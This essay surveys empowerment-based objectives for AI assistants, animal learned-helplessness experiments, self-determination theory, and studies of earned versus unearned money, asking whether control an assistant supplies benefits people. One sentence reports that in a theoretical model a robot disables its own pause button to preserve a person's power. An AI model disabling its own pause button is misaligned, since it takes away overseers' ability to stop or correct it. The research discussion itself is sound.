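I(s) = log2 Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. With that value, if a person chooses between two coin tosses that have four different possible results between them, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so their power is 0 bits. Channel capacity would be 1 bit, because the person determines which coin is tossed.

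The formula for C averages over everything that could happen next when the person pursues g, other people behave as expected and the robot follows its own policy. Because the average includes the robot's policy, the metric counts control that depends on the robot. Suppose each room in the hallway is a possible goal and there is no discount. If the robot opens any door on request, the person can attain every goal by asking, so all eight values of C are 1 and the person has 3 bits. Keys or lock-picking lessons would also make every C equal to 1. Finding the 2 bits that depend on the robot would require repeating the calculation with a robot that did nothing, which would make C equal to 0 for the six locked rooms.

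An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), instead models people as cautious planners who prepare for the worst thing the robot has not ruled out. If the robot has made no promise about the doors, such a person may not bother to ask for help. But the paper still uses the robot's actual behaviour to calculate whether the person would succeed, so help that the person asks for and gets counts in full.

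Unreliable help lowers the metric. If the doorman permanently refused one request in ten, C would fall to 0.9 for the locked rooms, and the sum would be 2 + 6 × 0.81, or 6.86, which gives 2.78 bits. Slow help lowers it too. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a doorman who always opened the door but took one extra step would give the same 2.78 bits, so the robot would have some reason to hand over the keys.

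People's own competence can affect their measured power through the robot's model of how they choose. Heitzig and Potham analyse a menu from which a person tends to pick the right option but sometimes errs, where β_h measures how well they choose. With six options and ζ = 2, raising β_h from 2 to 3 increases the chance of picking the right option from 60% to 80%, and the person's power from 1.1 bits to 1.9. The objective would therefore reward a robot that could teach people to choose better for doing so.

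It would also get credit for catching their mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives a robot one of two orders and picks the wrong one 10% of the time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, C is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it first asks for confirmation. C would also reach 0.96 with a robot that obeys at once if the person learned to make mistakes only 3% of the time, so the metric doesn't distinguish a person's own accuracy from the robot's checking.

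Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to teach people useful skills, but they call this an intuition and do not prove it. They say that reducing people's dependence "would require additional tweaks", such as making the robot allow for its own failure. The paper is entirely theoretical. In its model of a person who loses power when the robot is inactive, the robot disables its own pause button if the loss is large enough.

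### When looking further ahead favours lasting control

The formulas so far score a person's control at a given moment. An assistant that plans ahead adds up these scores over time, but that may not be enough to make it prefer giving people keys and lessons to opening doors for them. Planning ahead did improve the assistant's help in the simulated grid. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports that an assistant with γ at 0, which always took the most empowering next step, did far worse than one with γ at 0.9.

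Counting future empowerment favours lasting control only if the assistant expects to be absent, slow or busy. Otherwise the person has 3 bits every day whether the assistant acts as doorman or gives them keys, so the totals are equal over any period. If cutting the keys takes an afternoon, the doorman's total is slightly higher. But an assistant with many people to help has a reason to give them keys, because it can't stand at everyone's door at once and the keys free it to do something else.

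Lessons require the person to give up more empowerment at first than keys do. Suppose the lessons take ten days, during which the assistant leaves the locked doors shut so that the person can practise. The person has 1 bit of empowerment on each of those days instead of the 3 they would have with a doorman, a total loss of 20 bits. In return, they have 2 extra bits on every day after the assistant leaves. Over 100 equally weighted days, lessons raise total empowerment if the assistant will be away for more than ten of the remaining 90. If it will be there throughout, lessons only lower the total.

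Discounting makes lessons less attractive, because they reduce the person's control at first and increase it only later. If each day counts for 99% as much as the day before and the future has no end, the later gain outweighs the early loss only if the assistant will leave within about 233 days. At 90%, the gain never outweighs the loss, even if the assistant leaves as soon as the lessons are over. An assistant with γ at 0, the setting in Empower, has no reason to give lessons that leave the person with less control today.

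These sums also assume that the assistant's model of the world includes people's ability to learn. If the model treats a person's skills as fixed, the calculated benefit of teaching that person is zero, however far ahead the assistant plans. Heitzig and Potham allow a person's decision-making to vary from one state to another, which would let a robot plan to improve it, but someone would still have to build learning into the robot's model.

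The same applies to skills that fade. In Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective, each day adds a penalty of 2^(−I) for a person with I bits of power, if both inequality-aversion parameters are 1. The penalty is 1/8 at 3 bits, 1/2 at 1 bit and 1 at 0 bits. Raising someone from 1 bit to 3 therefore lowers the daily penalty by 3/8, while letting them fall from 1 bit to 0 raises it by 1/2.

Suppose a robot doorman's help leads someone to forget how to open even the two doors they used to manage. The person gains less from each day of help than they lose on each later day without it, so a robot whose model predicted that it would leave early enough would have a reason to avoid this kind of help. But if the model assumes the robot will always be there, the lost skill doesn't affect the score, because the person can still get into all eight rooms by asking.

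## What learned-helplessness experiments show about supplied control

All of these objectives rest on the assumption that control does people good even when somebody else provides it. In the model with two kinds of control, b is how much good granted control does compared with control people win for themselves. Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments relevant to b, mostly on animals. They give one animal control over an event, expose another to the same event without control, and compare how the two behave afterwards.

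### Dogs that could stop a shock

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recount in *From helplessness to controllability* that the research began by accident. Students at the University of Pennsylvania had trained dogs to associate a tone with an electric shock they could not avoid. Most of these dogs later failed to learn to jump over a low hurdle to escape a shock, though other dogs learned this easily. Two other students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, suspected that the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference.

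Seligman and Maier (1967) tested this idea in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group hung in a hammock and received 64 shocks to their hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. A dog could end each shock by pressing a panel with its head; otherwise the shock stopped after 30 seconds. The yoked group received the same number of shocks, each as long as the escape group's average for that trial, but pressing the panels did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

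A day later, the experimenters gave every dog ten trials in a box with two compartments. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and a shock began ten seconds later unless the dog had jumped the barrier into the other compartment.

| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed at least 9 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
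| No earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape and yoked groups had received the same amount of shock, so the shock alone can't explain the difference. Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the escape group because the dogs never learned to press the panel, which might have made that group's results look better. But when they later tested one of these dogs in the box, it escaped normally.

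In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before going into the hammock for 64 shocks they could not stop. When they returned to the box, they did about as well as dogs that had never had the inescapable shocks. Dogs that went straight into the hammock failed to escape far more often. Seligman and Maier called this protection immunization.

They then ran another nine dogs whose first shocks in the box ended at set times, whether or not they jumped. These dogs gained no protection, so the immunized dogs' protection must have come from being able to escape, not from familiarity with shocks or the box. The immunized dogs also pressed the panels in the hammock more often than the others, although the panels did nothing.

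### Contingency

The definition of control behind these experiments compares two conditional probabilities: the probability of an outcome if the animal acts, and the probability of the same outcome if it does not. An outcome is contingent on an action when the two differ. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, describe contingency as the difference between them:

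ΔP = P(O | A) − P(O | not A)

In the escape group, a shock was almost certain to stop if the dog pressed a panel and likely to continue if it didn't, so ΔP was close to 1. For a yoked dog, the shock was equally likely to stop whether or not the dog pressed the panel, so ΔP was 0. A negative ΔP also means control, because the animal can bring about the outcome by not responding.

To work out whether it has control, an animal needs to know how likely a shock is to end both when it responds and when it does nothing. A yoked dog must sometimes have pressed a panel just as a shock ended, and if it had noticed only these coincidences, it would have had a reason to keep pressing. But the yoked dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks, which fits the idea that they also registered how often shocks ended when they did nothing.

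Contingency (ΔP) is related to empowerment. With two possible actions and one outcome, empowerment is zero exactly when ΔP is zero. If each of two doors opens onto the wrong room one time in ten, ΔP is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and empowerment is 0.53 bits.

A yoked dog had no control over the shock, but it could still move its head and push the panels, and the full formula for empowerment would count these effects as control.

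### Control as the active ingredient

Seligman and Maier originally proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions were useless. But prolonged shock may instead make any animal passive unless it learns that it has control. As *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out, both explanations predict the same behaviour in every shock experiment, so researchers had to intervene in the brain to tell them apart.

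Baratta and colleagues review later experiments in which a rat receives shocks to its tail and can end them by turning a wheel. A second, yoked rat receives the same shocks, but turning its wheel has no effect. Prolonged shock activates serotonin-producing neurons in the brainstem, which increase fear and suppress escape. When turning the wheel works, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those neurons.

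Researchers silenced the prefrontal region in rats that had a working wheel. The rats learned to turn it as fast as usual, but afterwards they were as fearful and as bad at escaping as rats that had no control. When researchers instead activated the region in yoked rats, those rats later escaped well, although they had never been able to stop a shock.

Baratta and colleagues conclude that passivity is the default response to prolonged adversity and that detecting control suppresses it. This reverses the original theory, in which lack of control did the damage, and strengthens the case for supplied control. In the revised theory, a working wheel actively protects the animal instead of merely sparing it a harm, and the protection carries over to places without a wheel. In one experiment, rats that had controlled shocks were protected a week later when another rat defeated them, on a different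 floor of the building and with different experimenters. In another, adolescent rats that had turned the wheel were still protected 56 days later.

However, control protected male rats only if they learned to turn the wheel using brain circuits that track an action's outcome. Female rats turned the wheel just as well but relied more on habit circuits, and control did not protect them. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex, they switched to the outcome-tracking circuits and control protected them too.

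Nobody knows whether men and women differ in the same way. But two animals can have the same amount of control, measured in bits, and benefit very differently from it. Someone who taps the same button on an assistant every morning without thinking might benefit as little as the female rats did.

### How far the effects reach

After a single session of inescapable shock, helplessness usually lasted only two or three days. Seligman and Groves (1970), in *Nontransient learned helplessness*, found that dogs still failed to escape a week after repeated, spaced sessions. Five of the six most passive dogs in the 1967 experiment also failed every trial when retested a week later. But they had already failed in the same box the day after the shocks, so returning to it may have revived the effect.

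Control also left many effects of stress unchanged. Rats that could end the shocks lost some of their preference for sugar water and ran less, just as yoked rats did. Their stress hormones rose as much, and their immune systems reacted the same way. If people are similar, b could be high for some parts of flourishing, such as willingness to try, and close to zero for others.

People do show some of the same behaviour. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed people either to noise they could not stop or to problems with no solution. Both experiences made people worse at escaping noise and at solving anagrams, so the effect spread from one kind of task to another.

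Wang and Delgado (2021), in *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, studied whether control could reverse this passivity. On each trial, their 22 participants could try to avoid an unpleasant four-second tone or give up and hear it for two seconds. At first every attempt failed, and people increasingly gave up. In the last phase, half of all attempts after the first succeeded, and people began trying again. They seem to have done so because their attempts sometimes worked, even though trying still left them with two seconds of noise on average, the same as giving up.

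### Control over good things

An assistant mostly brings people good things or removes small obstacles, but the lasting protection seen in shock experiments may depend on adversity. When researchers activated rats' prefrontal cortex without any shock, the rats gained no immunity, and Baratta and colleagues suggest that someone who experiences only positive events may not gain any either. Experiments with rewards are therefore a closer guide to assistance than experiments with shocks.

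For *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986) raised 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four, starting in the second month of life. Two groups, the Masters, had devices they could operate to get food, water and treats. Two Yoked groups had the same devices, but theirs did not work. Whenever a Master monkey operated a device successfully, the Master and Yoked groups received rewards at the same moment. The fifth group grew up in a standard laboratory cage without the devices or the same variety of rewards.

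In the second half of their first year, the Masters showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot than the Yoked monkeys did and explored an unfamiliar playroom more. When the experimenters separated the monkeys from their companions, the Masters coped better only when they could actively do something about it.

On most measures, the Yoked monkeys did not differ from those in the standard cage. This suggests that the Masters gained from having control, and that getting rewards regardless of their actions did the Yoked monkeys little good or harm. Seligman and Maier had predicted that giving animals food regardless of what they did would make them worse at learning to obtain it. The monkey results give this prediction little support, but Mineka and colleagues tested fear and exploration, not that kind of learning.

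The study was small, and monkeys that live together influence one another, so in effect it compared two cages of Masters with two cages of Yoked monkeys. *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses* (Roma, Champoux and Suomi, 2006) reports a similar experiment with 12 infants. For 12 weeks, some could get treats by pressing a lever, while their yoked counterparts received treats whatever they did. At five months, the monkeys with working levers were more active in an unfamiliar place, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose less. But these differences appeared only when the monkeys were alone, and control over treats had no detectable effect in a group.

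Monkeys that pressed the lever more were more active and less stressed in the new place. Using control may matter as well as having it. That would support measures, such as effective empowerment, that count what people actually do. But it is equally possible that bold monkeys both press levers more and cope better with new places.

A later experiment found no benefit from control. Brunelli, Blake and Willits (2014), in *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors*, gave 12 infant monkeys woolly artificial mothers. Six of the mothers produced a heartbeat when the infant pushed a button and a recorded monkey call when it squeezed a pacifier. The other six looked the same but didn't respond. The two groups of infants did not differ significantly. Both explored more and clung less to their companions than ten infants without an artificial mother, so the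 soft, climbable object seems to have helped while its responses added little.

With only six infants in each set, Brunelli and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect. Control over a heartbeat may also matter much less to an infant monkey than control over food.

### Who supplied the lever

None of the animals earned their control. Experimenters built the panels, wheels and levers, connected them, and could have disconnected them at any time. The animals still benefited, so these experiments give no reason to think control is worthless merely because someone else supplies it. They count against an assistant that delivers good outcomes, like the compulsory trips to the park, regardless of what a person does.

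Some experimenters supplied the action itself. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly compelled passive dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, which reduced their failure to escape. *Learned helplessness in the rat* (1975) reports that similar guidance prevented passivity. Experimenters put rats through the motions of jumping to escape until the rats learned to do it, and only their yoked partners became passive. This guidance resembles an assistant that teaches more than one that acts on request, because the animals could then escape by themselves.

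In the model's terms, the experiments suggest that b is above zero for some kinds of benefit. They can't show how close b is to 1, because they don't compare granted control with self-won control. That would need a third group of monkeys that earned their levers, for example by solving puzzles, and then received the same rewards from them as monkeys that were given theirs. If the monkeys that earned their levers were bolder, b would be below 1.

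The animals also had to do more for their rewards than people do when they ask an assistant for help. In Roma and colleagues' study, monkeys with working levers pressed more than the yoked monkeys did, so they had more practice and exercise as well as more control. In the rat experiments, effort alone can't explain the benefit, since rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex turned the wheel just as well and gained no protection. The monkey studies had no equivalent test. If some of the Masters' confidence came from practice, an assistant that does everything after a brief request might build less confidence.

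The amount of control was also small. *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, a review of animal research, notes that most studies of control examine whether an animal can start or stop something, not whether it can choose among options. Such experiments compare having no control over an important event with having a little. They offer little evidence about how much good an assistant would do by, for example, giving someone sixteen options instead of eight.

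The lasting protection in animals also does not guarantee that people will persist after losing access to an assistant. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost AI help gave up more often than people who had never had it.

### Asking and anticipating

An assistant that acts only on request keeps its help contingent. The person gets help if they ask and none if they don't, so ΔP is 1. Now suppose the assistant still answers every request but also anticipates needs, and provides the same help unasked in a share q of cases. The probability of help is then 1 if the person asks and q if they don't, so

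ΔP = 1 − q

If the assistant anticipates half of the person's needs, ΔP falls to 0.5, and the person's control over whether help arrives falls from 1 bit to 0.32. If it anticipates 95% of them, ΔP falls to 0.05 and control to 0.03 bits. The person then gets help nearly all the time, but asking for it makes hardly any difference, much like pressing the lever in a Yoked monkey's cage.

This result holds only if the person cannot refuse. If they can reliably decline before the assistant acts, the magnitude of ΔP returns to 1, because whether the help arrives depends on whether they say no. An assistant that learns from what a person did last month also gives them some influence over what it does this month. Anticipation removes contingency only when the assistant would do the same thing whatever the person does.

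Acting on request doesn't guarantee that outcomes depend on what the user does, either. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (2026) argues that AI systems used for education or coaching should respond differently depending on what people do, and should reinforce effective behaviour specifically. A chatbot that praises every essay gives feedback when asked, but the student has no control over whether that feedback is favourable, because the chatbot praises bad essays as often as good ones.

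People also dislike unrequested help for reasons that have little to do with contingency. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation. Each worker imagined either requesting help or receiving an unexpected message offering it, from either ChatGPT or a colleague. They then rated how much the helper made them doubt themselves, for instance by making them question their competence. Unrequested help from ChatGPT was more threatening than requested help (an average of 2.70 versus 2.37), but this difference explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. The difference was larger for a colleague (2.83 versus 1.83).

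In a second study, 571 workers read about an AI add-on for PowerPoint. The average threat was 2.47 if the worker had requested help, 2.93 if the add-on offered help and asked permission, and 2.84 if it produced a draft without asking. The last two figures did not differ significantly. An offer leaves the decision to the worker, so if loss of control were the main problem, asking permission should have reduced the threat.

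The threat seems to come from what unrequested help implies about a person's competence, which self-determination theory considers a basic psychological need. Similarly, Adam, Diebel and Goutier found in an experiment with 199 software developers that help the assistant initiated was threatening only if the assistant was more competent than the developer. But Harari and Amir's participants only imagined receiving help, and the messages they read differed in tone as well as in who took the initiative.

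*ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that uses sensor data to work out when someone might want help. Its 20 participants preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, to questions about whether they needed help, which they often found an unnecessary interruption. Telling someone unprompted when the bus arrives leaves the decision to them and may increase their control, because they can now choose between waiting and walking, whereas booking a taxi without asking makes that choice for them.

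People's sense of control does not always match how much control they have over each event. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes earlier research in which a little computer assistance supported people's sense of agency but a lot of assistance reduced it, even when the assistance helped them reach their goals. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), some people pressed a button to get help with a problem, and others received help on a timer they had set. Both groups performed about equally well, and the timer group did not report a loss of agency, although they had less direct control over when help arrived.

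A person can therefore control a proactive assistant by choosing its settings instead of approving each action. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes letting people choose whether an assistant stays silent, asks before helping or helps straight away. One participant pointed out that how much help a person wants can change within a single session. A setting that someone chose a year ago and forgot gives them much less control in practice than a button they use every day.

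## Whether control has to be earned to do people good

Studies of people come closer than the animal experiments to showing whether control does more good when it is earned. Psychologists have examined what people need to do well, and economists have compared people who worked for their money with people who were given it.

### Three psychological needs

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing self-determination theory in the 1970s. It holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024) defines autonomy as experiencing one's behaviour as willing and self-endorsed, competence as feeling effective in one's environment, and relatedness as feeling care and connection with other people.

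These needs concern how people experience what they do, whereas empowerment measures how much they could change. The person whose assistant takes them to the park regardless of what they say still has autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense if they love the park and go gladly. Someone who has eight options but whose family insists on one of them may have three bits of control and very little autonomy.

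Slemp and colleagues combined results from 881 samples, covering 443,556 people. People whose teachers, bosses, parents, clinicians or friends supported the three needs were much more likely to feel that those needs were satisfied. They also reported much higher well-being and performed somewhat better. The pattern was broadly similar across cultures. But contented people may also see their bosses as more supportive, and some of the associations were weaker when more time passed between the measurements, as would happen if people's mood on the day influenced both answers.

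Experiments avoid some of this problem. *A meta-analysis of self-determination theory-informed intervention studies in the health domain* (Ntoumanis, Ng and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 experimental studies of programmes to improve people's health. Many such programmes train doctors, partners or others to offer real choices, give useful feedback and acknowledge the person's point of view. The programmes had small to medium effects on most measures of needs and motivation, and small positive effects on physical and psychological health. Supporting people's needs therefore seems to help them, though by less than the surveys might suggest.

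### Competence when an assistant does the work

Competence is the hardest of the three needs for an assistant to satisfy by doing things for people. Ntoumanis and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of 184 data sets, mostly non-experimental, in which competence was the main predictor of health. With the other factors held constant, people whose sense of competence was one standard deviation higher scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on psychological health. The equivalent figure for being willingly motivated was 0.06.

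Other people can help someone feel competent, but how they help matters. Ntoumanis and colleagues also describe a review of 74 interventions, in which the programmes raised people's sense of competence by about 0.6 standard deviations. The methods Slemp and colleagues list are clear expectations, feedback, guidance, shared knowledge and tasks that match a person's abilities. These all help people do something themselves, and doing it for them isn't on the list. In the hallway with locked rooms, lock-picking lessons would support competence, but having a doorman open the doors would not.

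Ntoumanis and colleagues describe competence as being able to bring about positive changes in desired outcomes, and a person with a reliable doorman can do that by asking. Whether this person feels effective probably depends on how much of the result they credit to themselves. A film director who doesn't operate the camera may still feel highly competent because directing takes skill, while asking for a door to be opened takes almost none. Granted control may therefore satisfy the need for competence when using it well is an accomplishment, but may not when a brief request is enough. Slemp and colleagues studied support from other people, so their evidence doesn't show how often an AI assistant would leave its user feeling effective.

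### Relying on others willingly

Autonomy is much easier to reconcile with help. Adolescence researchers once took it to mean independence from parents. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) explain in *Autonomy in adolescence* that debates over this reading led psychologists to distinguish independence from acting willingly, which is the sense of autonomy used in self-determination theory. A student who gladly takes a parent's advice about which subjects to study is acting autonomously while depending on someone else. A teenager can also be independent unwillingly, for example after being thrown out of the house by their parents.

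In *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003), Chirkov and colleagues studied 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Autonomy went with well-being across the four cultures, and among both men and women. This suggests that autonomy is not just Western individualism and may also benefit people in more collectivist societies.

People in authority can support autonomy too. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) reviews 60 meta-analyses related to the theory. One of these combined 72 workplace studies and found a correlation of 0.34 between managers' support for autonomy and employees' enjoyment of their work for its own sake. Richard Ryan is one of the theory's founders, so the review is not a neutral assessment. Still, employees depend on managers who can usually discipline or dismiss them, and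 the finding suggests that people can act willingly even when they depend on somebody with power over them.

Self-determination theory therefore gives no reason to reject control just because it was granted. A person who understands what an assistant does and prefers to leave some jobs to it can be fully autonomous. Their autonomy would be more doubtful if they kept using the assistant only because they could no longer manage without it.

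In the model with two kinds of control, autonomy can come with total control, C, but competence comes mostly with the self-won base, B. This suggests that b is more than 0 but less than 1, though the theory gives no reason to prefer any particular value.

### When earning a reward backfires

Some of the theory's best-known evidence favours gifts over earned rewards, contrary to what one might expect. In these experiments, people do an interesting activity, some for a reward, and researchers then see whether they continue when they are free to choose.

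Ryan and colleagues report a 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and others in which rewards such as money or prizes reduced people's later interest in a task if they expected the reward (a correlation of −0.18), but unexpected rewards had no effect. The correlation was also −0.18 for rewards for completing the task, and −0.14 for rewards for doing it well. When people got a reward whether or not they did the task, the correlation was only −0.07 and not statistically significant. Praise increased interest, with a correlation of 0.16.

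According to the theory, a reward with conditions can feel like pressure, so people start to see the activity as something they do for somebody else. Praise mainly shows them that they did well.

Behaviourists disputed these findings. Two meta-analyses in the 1990s found little or no such effect, and one called it a myth. Deci and colleagues re-examined the same data and found missing results, misclassified experiments and numerical errors. Their critics continued to reject the theory but did not dispute the errors. The effects are modest, and they concern interest in a particular activity, which is only a small part of how well a person's life goes.

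Still, they show that earning something involves effort and achievement, but can also mean meeting conditions that somebody else has set. A developer might conclude that people value only what they have earned, and build an assistant that refuses to help until the user has tried for ten minutes. That could protect the user's skills, but it could also make an activity they used to enjoy feel like homework.

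### Work, cash or neither

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) tested whether earning an income does people good by randomly assigning jobs among 745 Rohingya refugees. Comparing employed people with people who live on benefits is a poor way to find this out, because unemployed people may already be in worse health. The refugees had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and were living in camps in Bangladesh, where they could not legally take formal jobs. Only 11% of the sample had worked in the previous month, and 78% met the study's threshold for depression.

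The researchers divided 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, into three groups for eight weeks:

- People in 83 blocks received jobs that paid 150 taka (about $1.77) a day, for an average of three days a week.
- People in 33 blocks received 450 taka a week in cash, the same as the workers' average pay, for answering a five-minute weekly survey.
- People in the other 33 blocks received 50 taka a week for the survey and served as the control group.

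The workers walked around their block four times a day and recorded what 15 of their neighbours were doing by making marks under pictures of activities such as cooking, praying and sitting idle. The work took about two and a half hours a day and did not require literacy. The researchers estimate that the money, 450 taka a week, could at least double what a person consumed. The average participant had savings of 195 taka.

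The table shows how each group's well-being changed compared with the control group. The individual measures are in standard deviations, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Outcome | Work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Social contact | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
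| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Work improved every measure. It raised the overall index almost four times as much as cash did, and the gain from cash was too small to distinguish from zero. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests and reported fewer days of illness. The eight weeks of work reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps.

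The number of options people had can't easily explain these results. The cash group had the same income as the workers and more free time, so if anything they had slightly more control over how to live. Yet it was the workers whose sense of control rose. As with the Master and Yoked monkeys, both groups received the same reward, but only one had to work for it. Unlike the monkeys' treats, however, cash let people choose what to do with it, so the cash group did have granted control. It did them much less good than work did the workers.

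Life satisfaction is the exception. Cash raised it by 0.23 standard deviations, about 78% as much as work did, compared with 27% for the overall index and 5% for depression. These percentages are poor estimates of b, even though 27% is close to the 30% in the model's invented example. Given the margin of error for cash alone, the true share for the overall index could be anywhere from zero to about 70%. Work also provided more than earned money, so the difference between the two groups can't all be due to earning.

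The design may also have exaggerated the difference. Everyone who joined the study had said they were willing to work for two months and knew about the three groups, so some people in the cash group may have been disappointed that others got the jobs. Money also buys fewer options in a camp whose residents can't travel freely than it would in a city.

### Men, women and working for nothing

The gap between work and cash was concentrated among men.

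| Outcome | Women, work | Women, cash | Men, work | Men, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Depression | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Perceived value to family | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the study, concludes that women gained nearly as much from cash as from work. Both also made women more likely to think they should have a say in household decisions, and less tolerant of domestic violence. For women with little say at home, having their own money may have greatly increased their control, even though they had done almost nothing to earn it.

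Hussam and colleagues suggest that men in this community expect to be the breadwinners, so a handout can hurt their pride. Men who received cash did rate their value to their families slightly lower, but the change was too small to be reliable. The evidence for a real difference between the sexes is also weak. The analysis included only 223 women, all of whom had their husbands' permission to take part, and the difference between men and women was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Hussam and colleagues described the effects as concentrated among males in a 2021 version of the study, but in 2022 they called the evidence suggestive.

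At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. Their answer determined whether they got the work but not what it paid, so they had a reason to answer honestly. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. When the researchers offered these people 200 taka to answer a short survey instead, most of them, about 55% of all the workers, still chose the unpaid work. The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 66% for those willing to give up pay and work for free. Almost everyone who had wanted the extra week completed it.

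These choices are strong evidence that the refugees valued the work itself, since they had done it for two months and knew what it involved. They also suggest that earning money was not the main attraction, because people turned down 200 taka to do the job unpaid.

### What the job provided

A job brings pay, company, routine and purpose, and any of these might have helped the refugees. Hussam and colleagues checked several explanations but could test only a few by random assignment.

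Working seems to have mattered more than having a job. Workers' schedules varied from week to week, and with each extra day since they had last worked, their well-being fell by about 0.10 standard deviations and they felt more stressed. The hope of finding a better job later does not seem to explain the gains, since workers who received a certificate they could show to other employers did no better than workers who didn't.

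Company was probably not the main reason either. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people in the cash group, and the extra conversations took place on their days off. The researchers tested the value of routine by giving some workers a calendar showing their working days in advance. The calendar made no difference, but the test was weak because workers without one also had a routine. People who had been more idle before the study did not gain more from working, which counts against relief from boredom as the explanation.

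The researchers had told workers that their records would help aid organizations serve the camps, so the job had a purpose. To measure how useful people felt, the researchers asked them to rate their own value to their family on a scale where the most valuable member was a 10, and then to do the same for their community. Compared with the cash group, workers' ratings of their value to their family rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Their community ratings rose less, and most of that increase disappeared once the researchers accounted for how workers saw their place in the family.

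Feeling useful at home therefore has the most support as an explanation. It involves partly earning and partly exercising an ability. A man may feel useful because he brings home wages, but also because he has a job to do and does it well.

### Inherited and won wealth

If money has to be earned to do much good, people who inherit a fortune should be less happy than people who build one. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) examined this in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, using two surveys of millionaires in 17 countries, with 2,129 and 2,026 respondents. Respondents named the main sources of their wealth. The researchers counted inheritance and money from a spouse or partner as unearned, and savings, businesses, bonuses, investments and property as earned.

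In the first survey, people who named only earned sources averaged 5.88 out of 7 for life satisfaction, compared with 5.66 for people who named only unearned ones. The second survey asked about happiness, and the averages were 7.89 and 7.66 out of 10. These figures are adjusted for total wealth, age, country and several other differences. The gaps are small, but so were those between richer and poorer millionaires. In the first survey, average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across the four levels of wealth.

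Even these small differences may have little to do with earning. In the first survey, inheritance had almost no correlation with life satisfaction (−0.01), and the negative result came mostly from people who got their wealth from a spouse or partner (−0.13). The second survey showed the reverse, with −0.05 for inheritance and 0.00 for a spouse or partner. The researchers counted sources of wealth, not amounts, so if someone inherited $10 million and saved $100,000, their wealth would count as half earned. Donnelly and colleagues also point out that happier people tend to earn more, and that the two groups may differ in intelligence or conscientiousness.

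Lotteries are a better test of whether unearned money does people good, because chance decides who wins. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that lottery wealth raised Swedish winners' satisfaction with life for years. According to a summary by the Swedish Institute for Social Research, a large win makes people more content with life but not necessarily happier.

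Earlier studies of lottery winners, which Donnelly and colleagues review, were much smaller and gave mixed results. A 1978 study found that 22 winners, who had won about $480,000 on average, were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in everyday activities. A 2007 study of 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average found that they had more mental stress in the year of the win but slightly better well-being two years later.

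Unearned money made both the Swedish winners and the refugees who received cash more satisfied with their lives, despite their very different circumstances, but it did less for their mood. When people judge their lives as a whole, they may think mostly about their circumstances, which money improves no matter who provides it. Their mood may depend more on what they do all day.

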